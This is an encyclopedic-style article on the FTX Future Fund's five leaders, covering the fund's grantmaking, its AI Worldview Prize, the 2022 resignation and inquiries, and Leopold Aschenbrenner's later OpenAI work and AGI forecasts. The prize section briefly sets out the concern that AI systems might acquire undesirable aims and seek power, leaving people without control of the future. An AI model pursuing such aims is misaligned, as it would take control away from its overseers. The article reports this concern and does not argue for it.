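# The FTX Future Fund team: Nick Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Avital Balwit, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Will MacAskill

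## The Future Fund and the five people who ran it

The Future Fund was a philanthropic programme that made grants and investments during 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Its main causes included the safe development of artificial intelligence. Nick Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Avital Balwit, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Will MacAskill ran it. Most of the money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund opened to applicants at the end of February 2022. Its team resigned on 10 November, as FTX collapsed, with many promised grants still unpaid.

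FTX was based in the Bahamas and held customers' assets while they traded. It presented itself as "the safest and easiest way to buy and sell crypto", according to a later complaint by American regulators. Michigan Law Quadrangle reports that the regulators alleged Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, mixed customers' assets with its own.

The FTX Foundation was the exchange's charitable arm. It began in 2021 with a climate programme and a fellowship in the Bahamas, according to the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement. The Future Fund was its programme focused on the long-term future. In its launch announcement, the fund named Bankman-Fried as the foundation's primary funder and Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh as major contributors. All three worked with him at FTX or Alameda, so the fund's budget depended on one group of companies.

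Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and to act on them. Some of its members practise "earning to give", taking highly paid jobs so they can donate the pay. Bankman-Fried said he had gone into finance to do this. He had promised to give away his whole fortune, at one point an estimated $22 billion or more (Kahn 2022, *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*).

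Longtermism, which many effective altruists hold, is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermists worry most about existential risks, meaning catastrophes that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, because these would also deprive every later generation of its future. Engineered pandemics and advanced AI are the usual examples, and the fund listed both among its interests from its first day.

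### The team

Beckstead had worked in grantmaking since 2014 when he joined the FTX Foundation as chief executive in November 2021. He studied mathematics and philosophy at the University of Minnesota and earned a doctorate in philosophy at Rutgers. His thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), has a reputation as an important early contribution to longtermism, according to the EA Forum's *Nick Beckstead* entry. As a graduate student he co-founded the first American chapter of Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and he pledged half of his after-tax income until retirement. He then held a research fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and moved to Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, where he managed grants in several fields, including science and machine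 learning for AI safety.

Aschenbrenner had no comparable record in philanthropy. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, lists him as a valedictorian of Columbia University, and he had won a grant from Emergent Ventures, the economist Tyler Cowen's programme for promising people. In Marginal Revolution's *Announcing the Future Fund*, Cowen called him "a driving force behind this". His clearest contribution to the fund is the scheme for letting outsiders give its money away, which he and Beckstead announced on launch day in *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022).

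Ramakrishnan was the lawyer among the five. He earned a law degree from Yale in 2021 and also has a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *School Notes* (2023), which lists the ethics and governance of emerging technological risk among his research interests. He was on the launch team, and his name is on the fund's June 2022 progress report and the resignation letter. His day-to-day work is harder to establish, since neither the launch announcement nor the progress report describes a task specific to him.

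MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who co-founded the effective altruism movement and had spent his career promoting its ideas, was the best known of the five. The launch announcement lists him as one of four team members, with no separate title, and Kahn calls him an adviser; the two descriptions are compatible. MacAskill has described the role as unpaid and part-time, which means that the fund opened with at most three full-time people. By his account, he had worked with Beckstead for years, began discussing the foundation's strategy with him, and tried out the advisory role in about January 2022.

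Balwit joined after the launch. She had studied political and social thought along with cognitive science at the University of Virginia and won a Rhodes Scholarship to Oxford, where she planned a graduate degree in philosophy with a focus on existential risk. In the University of Virginia's *Avital Balwit, UVA's 55th Rhodes Scholar, Seeks to Prevent 'Existential Risk'*, the economist Anton Korinek described her interest in the possible effects of advanced AI, from great prosperity to mass unemployment. Balwit (2021) defended longtermism in *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism*, arguing that critics had misread the view and addressing the worry that people could use it to justify harm.

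The fund welcomed Balwit as a recent recruit in its June report. Some of her work was explaining the fund to the public. When an EA Forum reader was surprised by the sum offered in a blogging prize, she passed on Beckstead's calculation that, with 100 entrants, the expected payment would be about $5,000 each for a year of part-time writing.

### How the fund gave its money away

The team planned to distribute at least $100 million in 2022 and thought it could in principle distribute $1 billion. Its stated aim for the year was to test ways of giving that could expand to a very large scale. The first ones it tried left much of the work of finding projects to fund to people outside the fund.

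One was an open call, for which the team published a long list of project ideas and invited anyone to apply by 21 March. The team aimed to decide most cases within 14 days. It received more than 1,700 applications. First reviewers scored them out of ten, and the 20% that received a 6 or better were considered fairly closely. The fund financed 69 projects, which was 4% of all applications and 18% of those scoring 6 or better. By those percentages, roughly 60 of the 69 came from the higher-scoring group, so an application that scored below 6 had very little chance.

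Because the fund moved quickly, it left some administrative details unfinished. In comments under the launch announcement, several university administrators asked for the foundation's full name, address and proof of charitable status, which they needed before they could apply. One at the University of California, Irvine wrote that the university could not confirm that the foundation was tax-exempt.

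Regranting went further in handing over decisions. The Future Fund began with 21 regrantors, whose budgets typically ran from $250,000 to a few million dollars, and the process worked like this:

- The regrantor looked for a project, dealt with the people behind it and recommended a grant.
- The fund's staff checked the recommendation for possible harm, conflicts of interest and consistency with the foundation's charitable purpose. They did not repeat the regrantor's assessment of its merits.
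- If the staff approved, usually within 72 hours, the fund paid the grantee.
- The fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants, with something extra if it later financed a project they had started.

In April the team expanded the scheme to more than 100 regrantors, some with budgets as low as $100,000, and set aside over $100 million for a six-month trial. It also recruited "grant recommenders", who had no budget but whose suggestions the team treated with some deference.

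The fund kept the regrantors' names private, a choice that readers of the EA Forum debated. Some thought a public list would encourage people to flatter regrantors and tailor applications to their known tastes. One of them conceded that secrecy had its own risks, including nepotism and weak accountability, but judged these smaller.

The staff also made grants to projects they already knew and thought were good, and most of the money went to these projects. The figures below come from the Future Fund's June 2022 update, except the averages, which are calculated from those figures.

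| Method | Grants and investments | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | about $31 million | about $185,000 |
| Open call | 69 | about $26 million | about $380,000 |
| Staff-led | 25 | about $73 million | about $2.9 million |
| All | 262 | about $132 million | about $500,000 |

After four months, the fund had placed more than half its money through 25 decisions by its own staff, although it was set up to test decentralised giving. The largest were $15 million for Longview Philanthropy, which makes longtermist grants itself, about $14 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes the movement, and a $10 million investment in HelixNano, a company working on a Covid-19 vaccine against all variants. Kahn pointed out that Longview listed both Beckstead and MacAskill as advisers. The fund screened its regrantors for conflicts of interest, but the June update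 does not mention this tie in its account of the Longview grant.

AI received the most grants of any cause, 76 of the 262, but its $20 million was less than the $34 million for effective altruism or the $30 million for work on biological risk and recovery from catastrophe. Regrantors, who were outside the team, made 60 of the 76 AI grants. The largest of these regrants was $5 million to Ought, which was building a research assistant on a language model as part of its work on supervising AI systems. Others paid for summer study in AI safety for up to 100 students and for a new round of a well-known survey of AI researchers on when machines would outperform people. Through its open call, the fund gave $1.5 million to the mathematician Lionel Levine and his collaborators at Cornell to work on the theory of alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

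### What worked and what the team dropped

All five signed the progress report, *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022). Regranting was their favorite funding method. It took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call, and the team thought it would not have heard of most of the projects otherwise. In one case, a regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for him to turn down a law firm. But more than half of the regrantors had made no grants.

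The open call disappointed them. They had hoped that technology founders with some sympathy for longtermism would propose new ventures, but most of the promising applications came from effective altruists or people already working in the field. They had asked for projects that could grow very large, but applicants requested very large sums at the outset, sometimes hundreds of millions of dollars. The review took about twice as long as they had planned, and they spent much of that time debating borderline cases. They decided not to hold another open call in the following months. They also discontinued their project ideas competition and the public forms for recommending grants and prizes, which had yielded little.

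It is unclear how much the trial proved. One reader objected that three weeks was too short for someone with a full-time job and no contacts in effective altruism to hear of the call, form a plan and apply, so the shortage of new founders was weak evidence about whether such people existed. This is a good objection, and a second call with a longer window would have tested it. The verdict on regranting was also provisional. The team was grading its own programme less than three months after expanding it, based on whether the grants looked sensible, and it marked several results "too early to tell" in its update.

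The last published total is $160 million, as of 1 September 2022. Kahn reports this as the fund's figure for all grants awarded, but ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) treats it as the staff's share alone and adds more than $50 million from regrantors. The June total had included regrants, so the $160 million may already include some of that money, which makes it the safer number. Both totals count money promised but not necessarily paid, since the fund spread some grants over several years. The lists of awards could also mislead, as with the $7.5 million the fund had pledged to Our World in Data, a research publisher. Its founder told Kahn that the trustees had turned the offer down after due diligence and that no money had changed hands.

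### The AI Worldview Prize

In September 2022 the team turned to prizes, another method it had wanted to test, and offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change its mind about AI. The Future Fund considered AI the development most likely to alter humanity's course this century. It thought advanced systems might automate scientific discovery and push economic growth well above 10% a year. It worried that AI systems might acquire undesirable aims and seek power, so that people lost control of the future, or that a small group with an edge in the technology might gain enormous power and misuse it. The team admitted that its funding rested on judgements outsiders had not tested enough, and that the whole concern might be "a misguided sideshow".

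The contest concerned artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The announcement describes a world in which, for any job a person can do, some computer program can do it for $25 an hour or less. AGI would count as developed once AI systems had transformed the world as profoundly as that, even if a few jobs remained beyond them. The published probabilities, and the changes that would earn a prize, were these:

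| Proposition | Published probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity goes extinct or drastically curtails its potential through loss of control | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

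The numbers were Beckstead's. According to a footnote, they did not necessarily represent the views of the rest of the team or its funders, so they are weak evidence of what Aschenbrenner or Balwit, for example, believed at the time. Beckstead meant them as fair betting odds and did not claim to have derived them from a tested model.

He described his forecast as a rough trapezoid, with AGI about twice as likely to arrive in a given year at the start of the period as at the end of the century. The figures fit a chance of about 1% a year in late 2022 that falls in a straight line to about 0.5% a year in 2100, which adds up to just under 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100. The same line gives about 41% by 2070. Multiplying that by the 15% risk of catastrophe gives a roughly 6% chance that AGI would be built by 2070 and ruin humanity's future.

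Beckstead acknowledged that he relied heavily on reports from Open Philanthropy, his former employer. One of them put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 8%, based on general patterns in how long inventions take, without considering the details of AI. He raised his own estimate because he expected hardware and algorithms to keep improving, though he was extremely unsure how much computing power AGI would need. Progress in deep learning had impressed him enough that he would not rule out AGI within five to ten years, but no argument for dates that early had persuaded him to move far from his longer forecast.

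A contestant had to convince the same people who had published the estimates and spent tens of millions of dollars based on them. The team recognized this difficulty and arranged for a panel of superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting events, to review a selection of the entries independently. If the panel thought an entry deserved one of the large prizes and the fund had refused it, the author could still receive $200,000. The fund offered the same sum for the best new statement of its existing position and for the best critique of it, so an entrant who agreed with Beckstead could also win.

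The contest was to close on 23 December. After the resignation, Beckstead, writing in a personal capacity, added a note that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid. Open Philanthropy later ran a smaller successor. It offered $225,000 in prizes for six essays on two of the same questions, the chance of AGI by 2043 and the chance of catastrophe if AGI came by 2070.

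## The resignation and the dispute over what the team should have known

In early November 2022, the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's balance sheet consisted of FTT, a token FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not pay them. Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, reports that the team resigned on Thursday 10 November. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

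In their statement, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer do their work or process grants, and that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that funded them. They condemned any deception by FTX's leaders but said they did not yet fully understand what had gone wrong. They expected the fund to be unable to honour many of its committed grants, but gave no total. Though they no longer worked for the fund, they offered to answer grantees' questions as best they could.

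A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, conspiracy and money laundering, and a court sentenced him to 25 years in prison, according to Charity Times' *Charity backed by crypto currency fraudster cleared of mismanaging conflicts of interest* (2024). Ellison, Wang and Singh pleaded guilty, so all four donors the fund had named at its launch had taken part in the crime.

### What happened to the grants

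Some grantees never received money they had been counting on. Others had received it and now faced a possible clawback, in which a bankruptcy estate legally demands the return of money paid out before the bankruptcy. MacAskill wrote in *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024) that dozens of projects could not use funding they had received or expected.

Effective Ventures repaid all its FTX money. It was a pair of charities, one British and one American, that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours and several other projects. When FTX failed, the British charity held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and its affiliates, according to the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024). Its trustees set the money aside and obtained a formal defence against money laundering from the National Crime Agency, since dealing with suspected criminal funds can be an offence.

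In December 2023 the two charities announced a settlement with the FTX estate. They paid $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, as Robinson (2023) reported in *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*. The British charity paid about $4.2 million, leaving about $22.5 million for the American one. Robinson wrote that all the money came either from FTX or from funds whose original donors knew of and supported this use, so new donations would not pay for the settlement.

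Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone had accepted a Future Fund grant, wrote soon after the resignation that he thought clawbacks were unlikely. He was considering giving up much of the money anyway, to the people who had lost deposits rather than to FTX.

### The complaints from Alameda

The argument over the team's judgement goes back to events in 2018, before FTX existed. Bankman-Fried had founded Alameda the previous autumn with Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism. They recruited mostly effective altruists and planned to donate half the profits.

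In April 2018, four Alameda executives confronted Bankman-Fried and offered to buy him out, according to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023). In a planning document for the meeting, they accused him of "misreporting numbers" and of failing to tell investors about poor results, and wrote that "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". He refused to leave, and the four resigned, along with about half of the company's 30 employees.

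Four people told TIME that Mac Aulay and others then warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, later co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. By their account, Mac Aulay questioned Bankman-Fried's honesty, said he had taken sole ownership of the company after promising to share it, and accused him of inappropriate relationships with subordinates. At least three people warned MacAskill in 2018 and 2019. One of them wrote in an email that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor".

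If this account is right, Beckstead and MacAskill had reason to keep their distance from Bankman-Fried even without foreseeing a fraud, because they knew that close colleagues who shared his ideals had called him dishonest and left. Beckstead nevertheless agreed to run his foundation in 2021, and MacAskill agreed to advise it. In 2022 MacAskill offered to introduce Bankman-Fried to Elon Musk, who was then buying Twitter. MacAskill replied "Very much so!" when Musk asked if he vouched for Bankman-Fried.

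MacAskill has since said that he wanted Bankman-Fried and Musk to talk and had no strong view on Bankman-Fried's plans for Twitter. He was in touch with Musk because Musk had pledged to give away at least half of his enormous fortune. This helps explain why MacAskill introduced them, but is a weaker explanation for why he vouched for Bankman-Fried.

The comments beneath Beckstead and colleagues' resignation statement contain some of the earliest public testimony about the 2018 split, including conflicting accounts. Kerry Vaughan, who had worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism but not at Alameda, relayed what friends at Alameda had told him about poor controls, investors' money mixed with the firm's own, and a broken promise about ownership. He was confident that Beckstead and MacAskill had known about the broken promise, but he did not allege that anyone at the fund had known of fraud.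 Several readers distrusted him because he had later worked for Leverage Research, a group long at odds with the movement. Others replied that this was a reason to check his claims, not to ignore them.

Two former Alameda employees replied to Vaughan. One, writing anonymously, called his summary inaccurate. This person said Bankman-Fried had been unpleasant to work for and had an enormous appetite for risk, but that the latter was obvious to anyone who had heard him on a podcast. They also wrote that there was "no elaborate conspiracy". The other, posting as nbouscal, thought Vaughan had overstated one point but was not fundamentally wrong. The main problem, nbouscal thought, was Bankman-Fried's contempt for legal safeguards and his belief that rules did not apply to him.

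nbouscal is the more specific witness but had only second-hand knowledge of what the movement's leaders heard. The poster also appears to be Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer and friend of Mac Aulay whom TIME later quoted by name. The Forum comments and that part of TIME's report should not count as two independent sources.

Other people in the movement had heard very different things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, asked some of its leaders about Bankman-Fried in 2021 and learned only that the early breakup had been hard and that those who left felt cheated. Habryka wrote that almost everyone he spoke to had told him to assume that Bankman-Fried lied much more than most people. Both accounts can be true, because Habryka's informants feared retaliation and asked for confidentiality, so what people learned depended on whom they asked. After reading Yudkowsky's comment, Vaughan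 accepted that fewer leaders had known the details than he had believed, but he did not withdraw what he had said about Beckstead and MacAskill.

### Why the warnings lost their force

MacAskill's defence is that the complaints he heard were about how Bankman-Fried ran a company. The people who left Alameda had called Bankman-Fried reckless, uninterested in management, bad at handling conflict and unwilling to accept a lower return, and they expected Alameda to fail. When it and FTX made billions instead, it seemed to MacAskill that these critics had misjudged Bankman-Fried or that he had matured.

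He wrote that many of them drew this conclusion themselves. The investor most closely involved in the dispute kept money in Alameda, though less than before. During 2022, former staff, investors and advisers who had once had grievances were trading on FTX, accepting grants or working as regrantors. One former employee wrote of having "conceded epistemic defeat" about Bankman-Fried. MacAskill showed a draft of this account to several people who had left Alameda or cut their investment, and they told him it was accurate.

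Nobody who gave the early warnings claims to have foreseen the fraud. TIME's sources said so, and prosecutors date its start to 2019, after the split. West (2023), who had quit Alameda, makes the same point in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*. People who left before FTX existed could not have had first-hand knowledge of how it treated customers' money.

Outsiders with money at stake missed it too, including Sequoia, a leading venture capital firm that had invested in FTX. In March 2022, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 1.3% chance that FTX would default on any customer funds that year. A Forum user called Jonas V put the annual risk of customers losing money higher, at 10% in November 2021 and 5% in March 2022, but he was thinking of hacks and bad investments. He lost some of his own savings in the bankruptcy.

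All this makes it very hard to blame the team for failing to detect the fraud, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint about honesty. Alameda's high profits disproved the prediction that it would fail, but a dishonest trader can also make high profits. MacAskill now thinks he should have put less trust in the venture capitalists, because investors lose the same amount whether a start-up fails honestly or through fraud, and so have little reason to look for fraud in particular. One commenter under his *A personal statement on FTX* (2022) added that the fund's leaders knew more than the markets did about Bankman-Fried's personality and inner circle.

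The conduct of the former staff who came back is similarly hard to interpret. Another Forum user, huw, replied that staying close to FTX meant staying close to its money, so what these people did in 2022 is poor evidence of what they really thought of its founder. This seems too strong for those who kept their savings on the exchange, since they were risking their own money, but it is more convincing for those who took grants.

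It is also unclear whether the 2018 dispute was about management or ethics. MacAskill's list of the complaints he heard does not include lying, but TIME's sources say Mac Aulay raised honesty with him directly, and the executives' document contains many complaints about dishonesty. Some readers of Michael Lewis's *Going Infinite* thought the central issue was Bankman-Fried's refusal to tell investors that Alameda had misplaced $4 million. West checked the agenda for the resignation meeting and found no such item. He remembered Bankman-Fried mainly as a bad chief executive who played video games during meetings. People evidently left for different reasons, and MacAskill could have spoken mostly to those whose reasons were commercial.

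Bouscal told TIME that MacAskill had taken Bankman-Fried's side and "basically threatened" Mac Aulay in a phone call in late 2018. MacAskill told Greenberg (2024), in *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?*, that he did not remember making a threat. He said he had since contacted the person concerned, who agreed that the conversation was tense but did not think he had meant to intimidate them. He remembered the conversation being about something other than Alameda.

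He also told Greenberg that he had wondered only once in 2022 whether something was wrong with the company. In September he learned that FTX was seeking money from investors in the Middle East, which struck him as odd. He reasonably asked Singh whether the company was in trouble, and Singh, who later pleaded guilty, said no.

### One donor and overlapping boards

Some critics put less weight on what any one person knew than on how the movement was organised, because the people best placed to question Bankman-Fried had the most reason to want his money to keep coming. The fund depended on one group of donors, whose foundation Beckstead ran while sitting on the boards of both Effective Ventures charities. MacAskill advised the fund while sitting on the British board. The fund's large grant to the Centre for Effective Altruism therefore went to a project of the charities they helped to govern.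 TIME counted about $33 million in grants to organisations connected to MacAskill, roughly a fifth of the total the fund had announced.

The other trustees could not easily offer an outside view. A commenter on *Updates to the Effective Ventures US board* noted that all four members of the US board, including Beckstead, were current or former staff of Open Philanthropy, the movement's other very large funder.

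It was also unclear whose job it was to check. The Centre for Effective Altruism had announced in February 2021 that an outside firm was vetting everyone who gave it more than $20,000 a year. Jonas V took his worries to the centre's community health team, which he found short of resources. Other readers thought assessing a business was never that team's role, and one said Beckstead was the obvious person to have done it.

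MacAskill largely accepts the criticism of the structure. He wrote that his roles as trustee, fund adviser and best-known advocate of the movement interfered with one another once FTX fell, and that he should have started expanding the board and stepping down from it as early as 2017 or 2018. He also thinks that if people had shared their opinions of Bankman-Fried's character better, it would have helped only a little, and that knowing FTX had no functioning board, no risk department and no chief financial officer would have helped much more.

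This is the strongest argument of the three, because such a check did not require predicting a crime or settling an old quarrel. The people who left Alameda had complained of missing controls. Anyone taking a senior job at the foundation in 2021 could have asked whether FTX had since put those controls in place, and the answer would have been alarming whatever they thought of its founder. But the argument does not clear the individuals, since Beckstead and MacAskill were among those who could have asked for the check.

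Beckstead and MacAskill eventually left the Effective Ventures boards. From November 2022 they had stayed out of all business connected with FTX, which turned out to be much of what the boards discussed. Beckstead resigned from both boards on 23 August 2023. In *Nick Beckstead is leaving the Effective Ventures boards*, he explained that he could no longer contribute as much as he wanted. A reader asked why he had taken nine months to resign, when the same restrictions had applied since the collapse. MacAskill stepped down on 21 September. He had meant to wait for new trustees, but recruitment was slow, according to *Will MacAskill has stepped down as trustee of EV UK*. Effective Ventures later decided to turn its projects into separate organisations, each with its own board.

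### What the inquiries found

Effective Ventures commissioned the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. The firm reviewed tens of thousands of documents and interviewed dozens of people. Halperin (2023), the former federal prosecutor who led the investigation, confirmed that it found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud. The finding covers employees, project leaders and trustees, so of the five team members it applies to Beckstead and MacAskill.

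Ellison, Wang and Singh all testified at trial that only they and Bankman-Fried knew of the fraud. They were cooperating with prosecutors and could hope for lighter sentences if they helped convict others, so they had good reason to name anyone else who knew. Together with the Mintz finding, their testimony is strong evidence that none of the five Future Fund team members knew.

It does not show what Beckstead and MacAskill had heard about Bankman-Fried's honesty. Robinson acknowledged that "knowledge of criminal activity isn't the only concern". Effective Ventures did not publish the report, and Robinson said that doing so could expose confidential testimony and waive legal privilege. Rebecca Kagan, who had resigned from the American board in April 2023, said that leaders of the movement had made "extensive and significant mistakes" and called for an external investigation with public results,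 according to *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership* (2024). In *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024), the American charity's chief executive conceded that it had made mistakes that hurt the community, but repeated that Mintz had found no knowledge of the fraud.

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened a statutory inquiry into the British charity in December 2022 and closed it in May 2024. The inquiry examined whether the trustees had protected the charity's money and how they had managed conflicts of interest. It found that they had acted quickly to protect the money and had met their legal duties in doing so.

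It was more critical on the second. Its report refers to the trustees Beckstead and MacAskill by role, as the chief executive of the FTX Foundation and an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. The inquiry found that it was not always clear whether they were acting for the charity or for the foundation. The charity did not require new trustees to disclose possible conflicts of interest until October 2022. It had also failed to follow or regularly review its financial policies as its income grew. But the Charity Commission (2024) found no evidence of improper conduct by the trustees or of mismanaged conflicts. It did not rule on the 2018 warnings, so its report does not show that Beckstead and MacAskill were right to set them aside.

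The Mintz investigation also delayed public accounts from MacAskill and Beckstead, the two people it most concerned. MacAskill had a blog post ready in March 2023, the month of TIME's report, but the lawyers feared it would influence other witnesses and told him they might resign if he published it. He responded to the report thirteen months later. Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions because of the investigation. In his EA Forum comments since the collapse, he has thanked departing colleagues and has not discussed FTX.

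TIME described warnings to only two of the five, Beckstead and MacAskill, and Vaughan named the same two. Aschenbrenner, Balwit and Ramakrishnan shared in the fund's decisions in 2022, but neither account shows that they had heard the complaints from Alameda.

Several records would settle most of what remains in dispute:

- The emails of 2018 and 2019 that TIME reviewed, in full, would show whether the warnings to MacAskill and Beckstead were about lying or only about management.
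- One person told TIME that the Centre for Effective Altruism had looked into its dealings with Alameda in 2019, and that MacAskill had conducted part of the review. Its findings, with the board's minutes, would show what the trustees knew when Bankman-Fried left the centre's board that year. MacAskill attributes the departure to a reform of the board and to Bankman-Fried's lack of time.
- The centre's vetting file on Bankman-Fried, if it kept one, would show whether anyone asked about controls at FTX.
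- Testimony from Mac Aulay and Beckstead would matter most. She could say exactly what she told each man, and he could say what he checked before he took the job.

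## Aschenbrenner and Balwit after 2022: AI companies and an AI hedge fund

Two of the five joined frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Balwit joined Anthropic and is still there. Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023 and lost his job about a year later. He then became far better known as an essayist and investor than he had been as a grantmaker.

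### Aschenbrenner at OpenAI

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist. The team studied how people could keep control of AI systems more capable than themselves. He co-wrote its best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which used a weak model in place of human supervisors. The researchers trained a much stronger model on the weak model's error-prone answers and found that the stronger model usually outperformed the weak one. This was encouraging, although a small model's mistakes may not resemble those people would make when supervising a superhuman system.

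OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024. Son (2026), in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*, reports that the company accused him of improperly sharing confidential information. Aschenbrenner says that after a hacker broke into OpenAI earlier, he told the board in a memo that foreign spies, particularly China's, could get past the company's defences. He maintains that the document he later shared was largely harmless and went to three outside researchers, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*.

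OpenAI said in 2024 that Aschenbrenner's security concerns had not led to his departure and that it disagreed with many of his claims about its work. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who also worked on safety at OpenAI, told Son that Aschenbrenner seemed to be trying to do the right thing and that the company overreacted. Aschenbrenner and OpenAI both accept that he sent a document outside the company, but they disagree about how sensitive it was and whether it was the real reason for dismissing him. Outsiders cannot settle either point without the document and the company's internal messages.

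### The argument of *Situational Awareness*

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a 165-page essay in which he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Two years earlier, the Future Fund had published a much longer timeline, with Beckstead giving a 20% chance of AGI by 2043. Aschenbrenner's argument extrapolates from AI progress, which he measures in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

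He starts with computing power. The amount developers used to train their best models had roughly tripled each year. He expected this to continue through 2027, with single clusters of chips eventually costing a trillion dollars and using more than a fifth of American electricity production. The obvious objection is that there may not be enough money and electricity to sustain this growth. Each further tenfold increase costs far more than the last, and investors have to pay before they know what the model will earn.

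Better algorithms add about another half an order of magnitude a year, because each year developers need only about a third of the computing power to get the same performance. This trend is harder to measure, since estimates depend on which tests researchers choose, and it may slow if the easiest improvements come first. Aschenbrenner also acknowledged that developers were running out of good text to train on. He expected them to solve this with new methods, such as having models practise on problems and learn from the results, and developers later made large gains that way.

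Together the two trends multiply "effective compute" by about ten each year. Aschenbrenner's best guess was that it would grow by five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000, in the four years after GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. His range was three to six orders of magnitude.

The third source of progress is what he called "unhobbling", which means removing practical limits that keep a model from using abilities it already has. A chatbot is limited in this way if it must answer at once, with no tools and no memory of the project. With time to think, tools and that memory, he argued, it could become a "drop-in remote worker". He had no trend line for this part, so his forecast that models would go from doing well on exams to doing useful work depended mostly on his judgement.

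He converted these gains into a date by comparing models with schoolchildren. He rated GPT-2, from 2019, as roughly a preschooler and GPT-4 as a smart high-schooler, and reasoned that a similar jump by 2027 should produce something like an expert. This comparison is the weakest part of the extrapolation, because models do not develop evenly as children do. A system can beat specialists on an exam and still fail at a simple task that takes several days. Equal increases in computing power also may not produce equal steps up a human scale.

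The essay then discusses superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Once AI could do the work of an AI researcher, a developer could run the equivalent of 100 million of them, and Aschenbrenner thought they might fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. The main difficulty is that researchers also need computing power for experiments, and running more copies of them does not provide more chips. He replied that automated researchers would choose better experiments and waste less computing power on mistakes. The speed of progress therefore depends on whether ideas or experiments are scarcer, and the historical trends he used cannot separate their effects because both grew together.

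His policy proposals follow from this speed. If a few algorithmic secrets and one file of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could decide which country leads, a thief could erase that lead overnight. He wanted developers to adopt security strong enough to resist foreign intelligence services. He also expected the US government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, in a project he compared to the Manhattan Project. He thought the United States needed a healthy lead over China, partly so that it could slow down and work on alignment at the critical moment.

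Many people who accept the case for security reject the race to build superintelligence. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence as likely to kill everyone, replied in June 2024 that Aschenbrenner was right about how soon it might come but wrong to plan on building it. An American crash programme would also give China a reason to start its own, which could use up the lead that was supposed to allow time for caution. And it would put an extraordinarily powerful technology in the hands of one government. The Future Fund had raised a similar concern about small groups in 2022.

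### How the forecasts have done

Many of the near-term predictions have come true. Aschenbrenner wrote in the essay that machines would "outpace many college graduates" by 2025 or 2026 (quoted in The Free Press), and they have. Stephen Witt listed several more successes in his November 2026 New Yorker profile of Aschenbrenner, quoted in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026). Spending on AI infrastructure rivals the American defence budget, Chinese spies have targeted AI companies, traditional software firms are struggling, and AI outperforms people with doctorates at intellectual tasks. The objection about money and electricity has so far been wrong, at least in predicting that the spending would stop.

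The economy has changed much less. Lutz (2026), in *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI*, compares Aschenbrenner's forecasts with recent American data. Unemployment was 4.1% in October, and growth is on course for about 3% this year, whereas Aschenbrenner has predicted more than 10%. Workers who use AI reported in August that it saved them about 2% of their time. These figures are stronger evidence against rapid adoption than against his forecast of what AI can do, because companies can take years to reorganise around a technology.

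The dates Aschenbrenner predicted for automated research and a government project have not yet arrived. He told Witt that 2027 would be the last year to feel "a little normal", as models begin to do a meaningful share of the research used to build their successors. In a letter to investors dated 24 November, he predicted "full-on superintelligence" in 2028 (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence’ in 2028*). He also told Witt that two people at his firm do the work of about 60 software engineers. That would be close to the remote worker he described in 2024, but it is his own estimate, and he profits if investors believe it.

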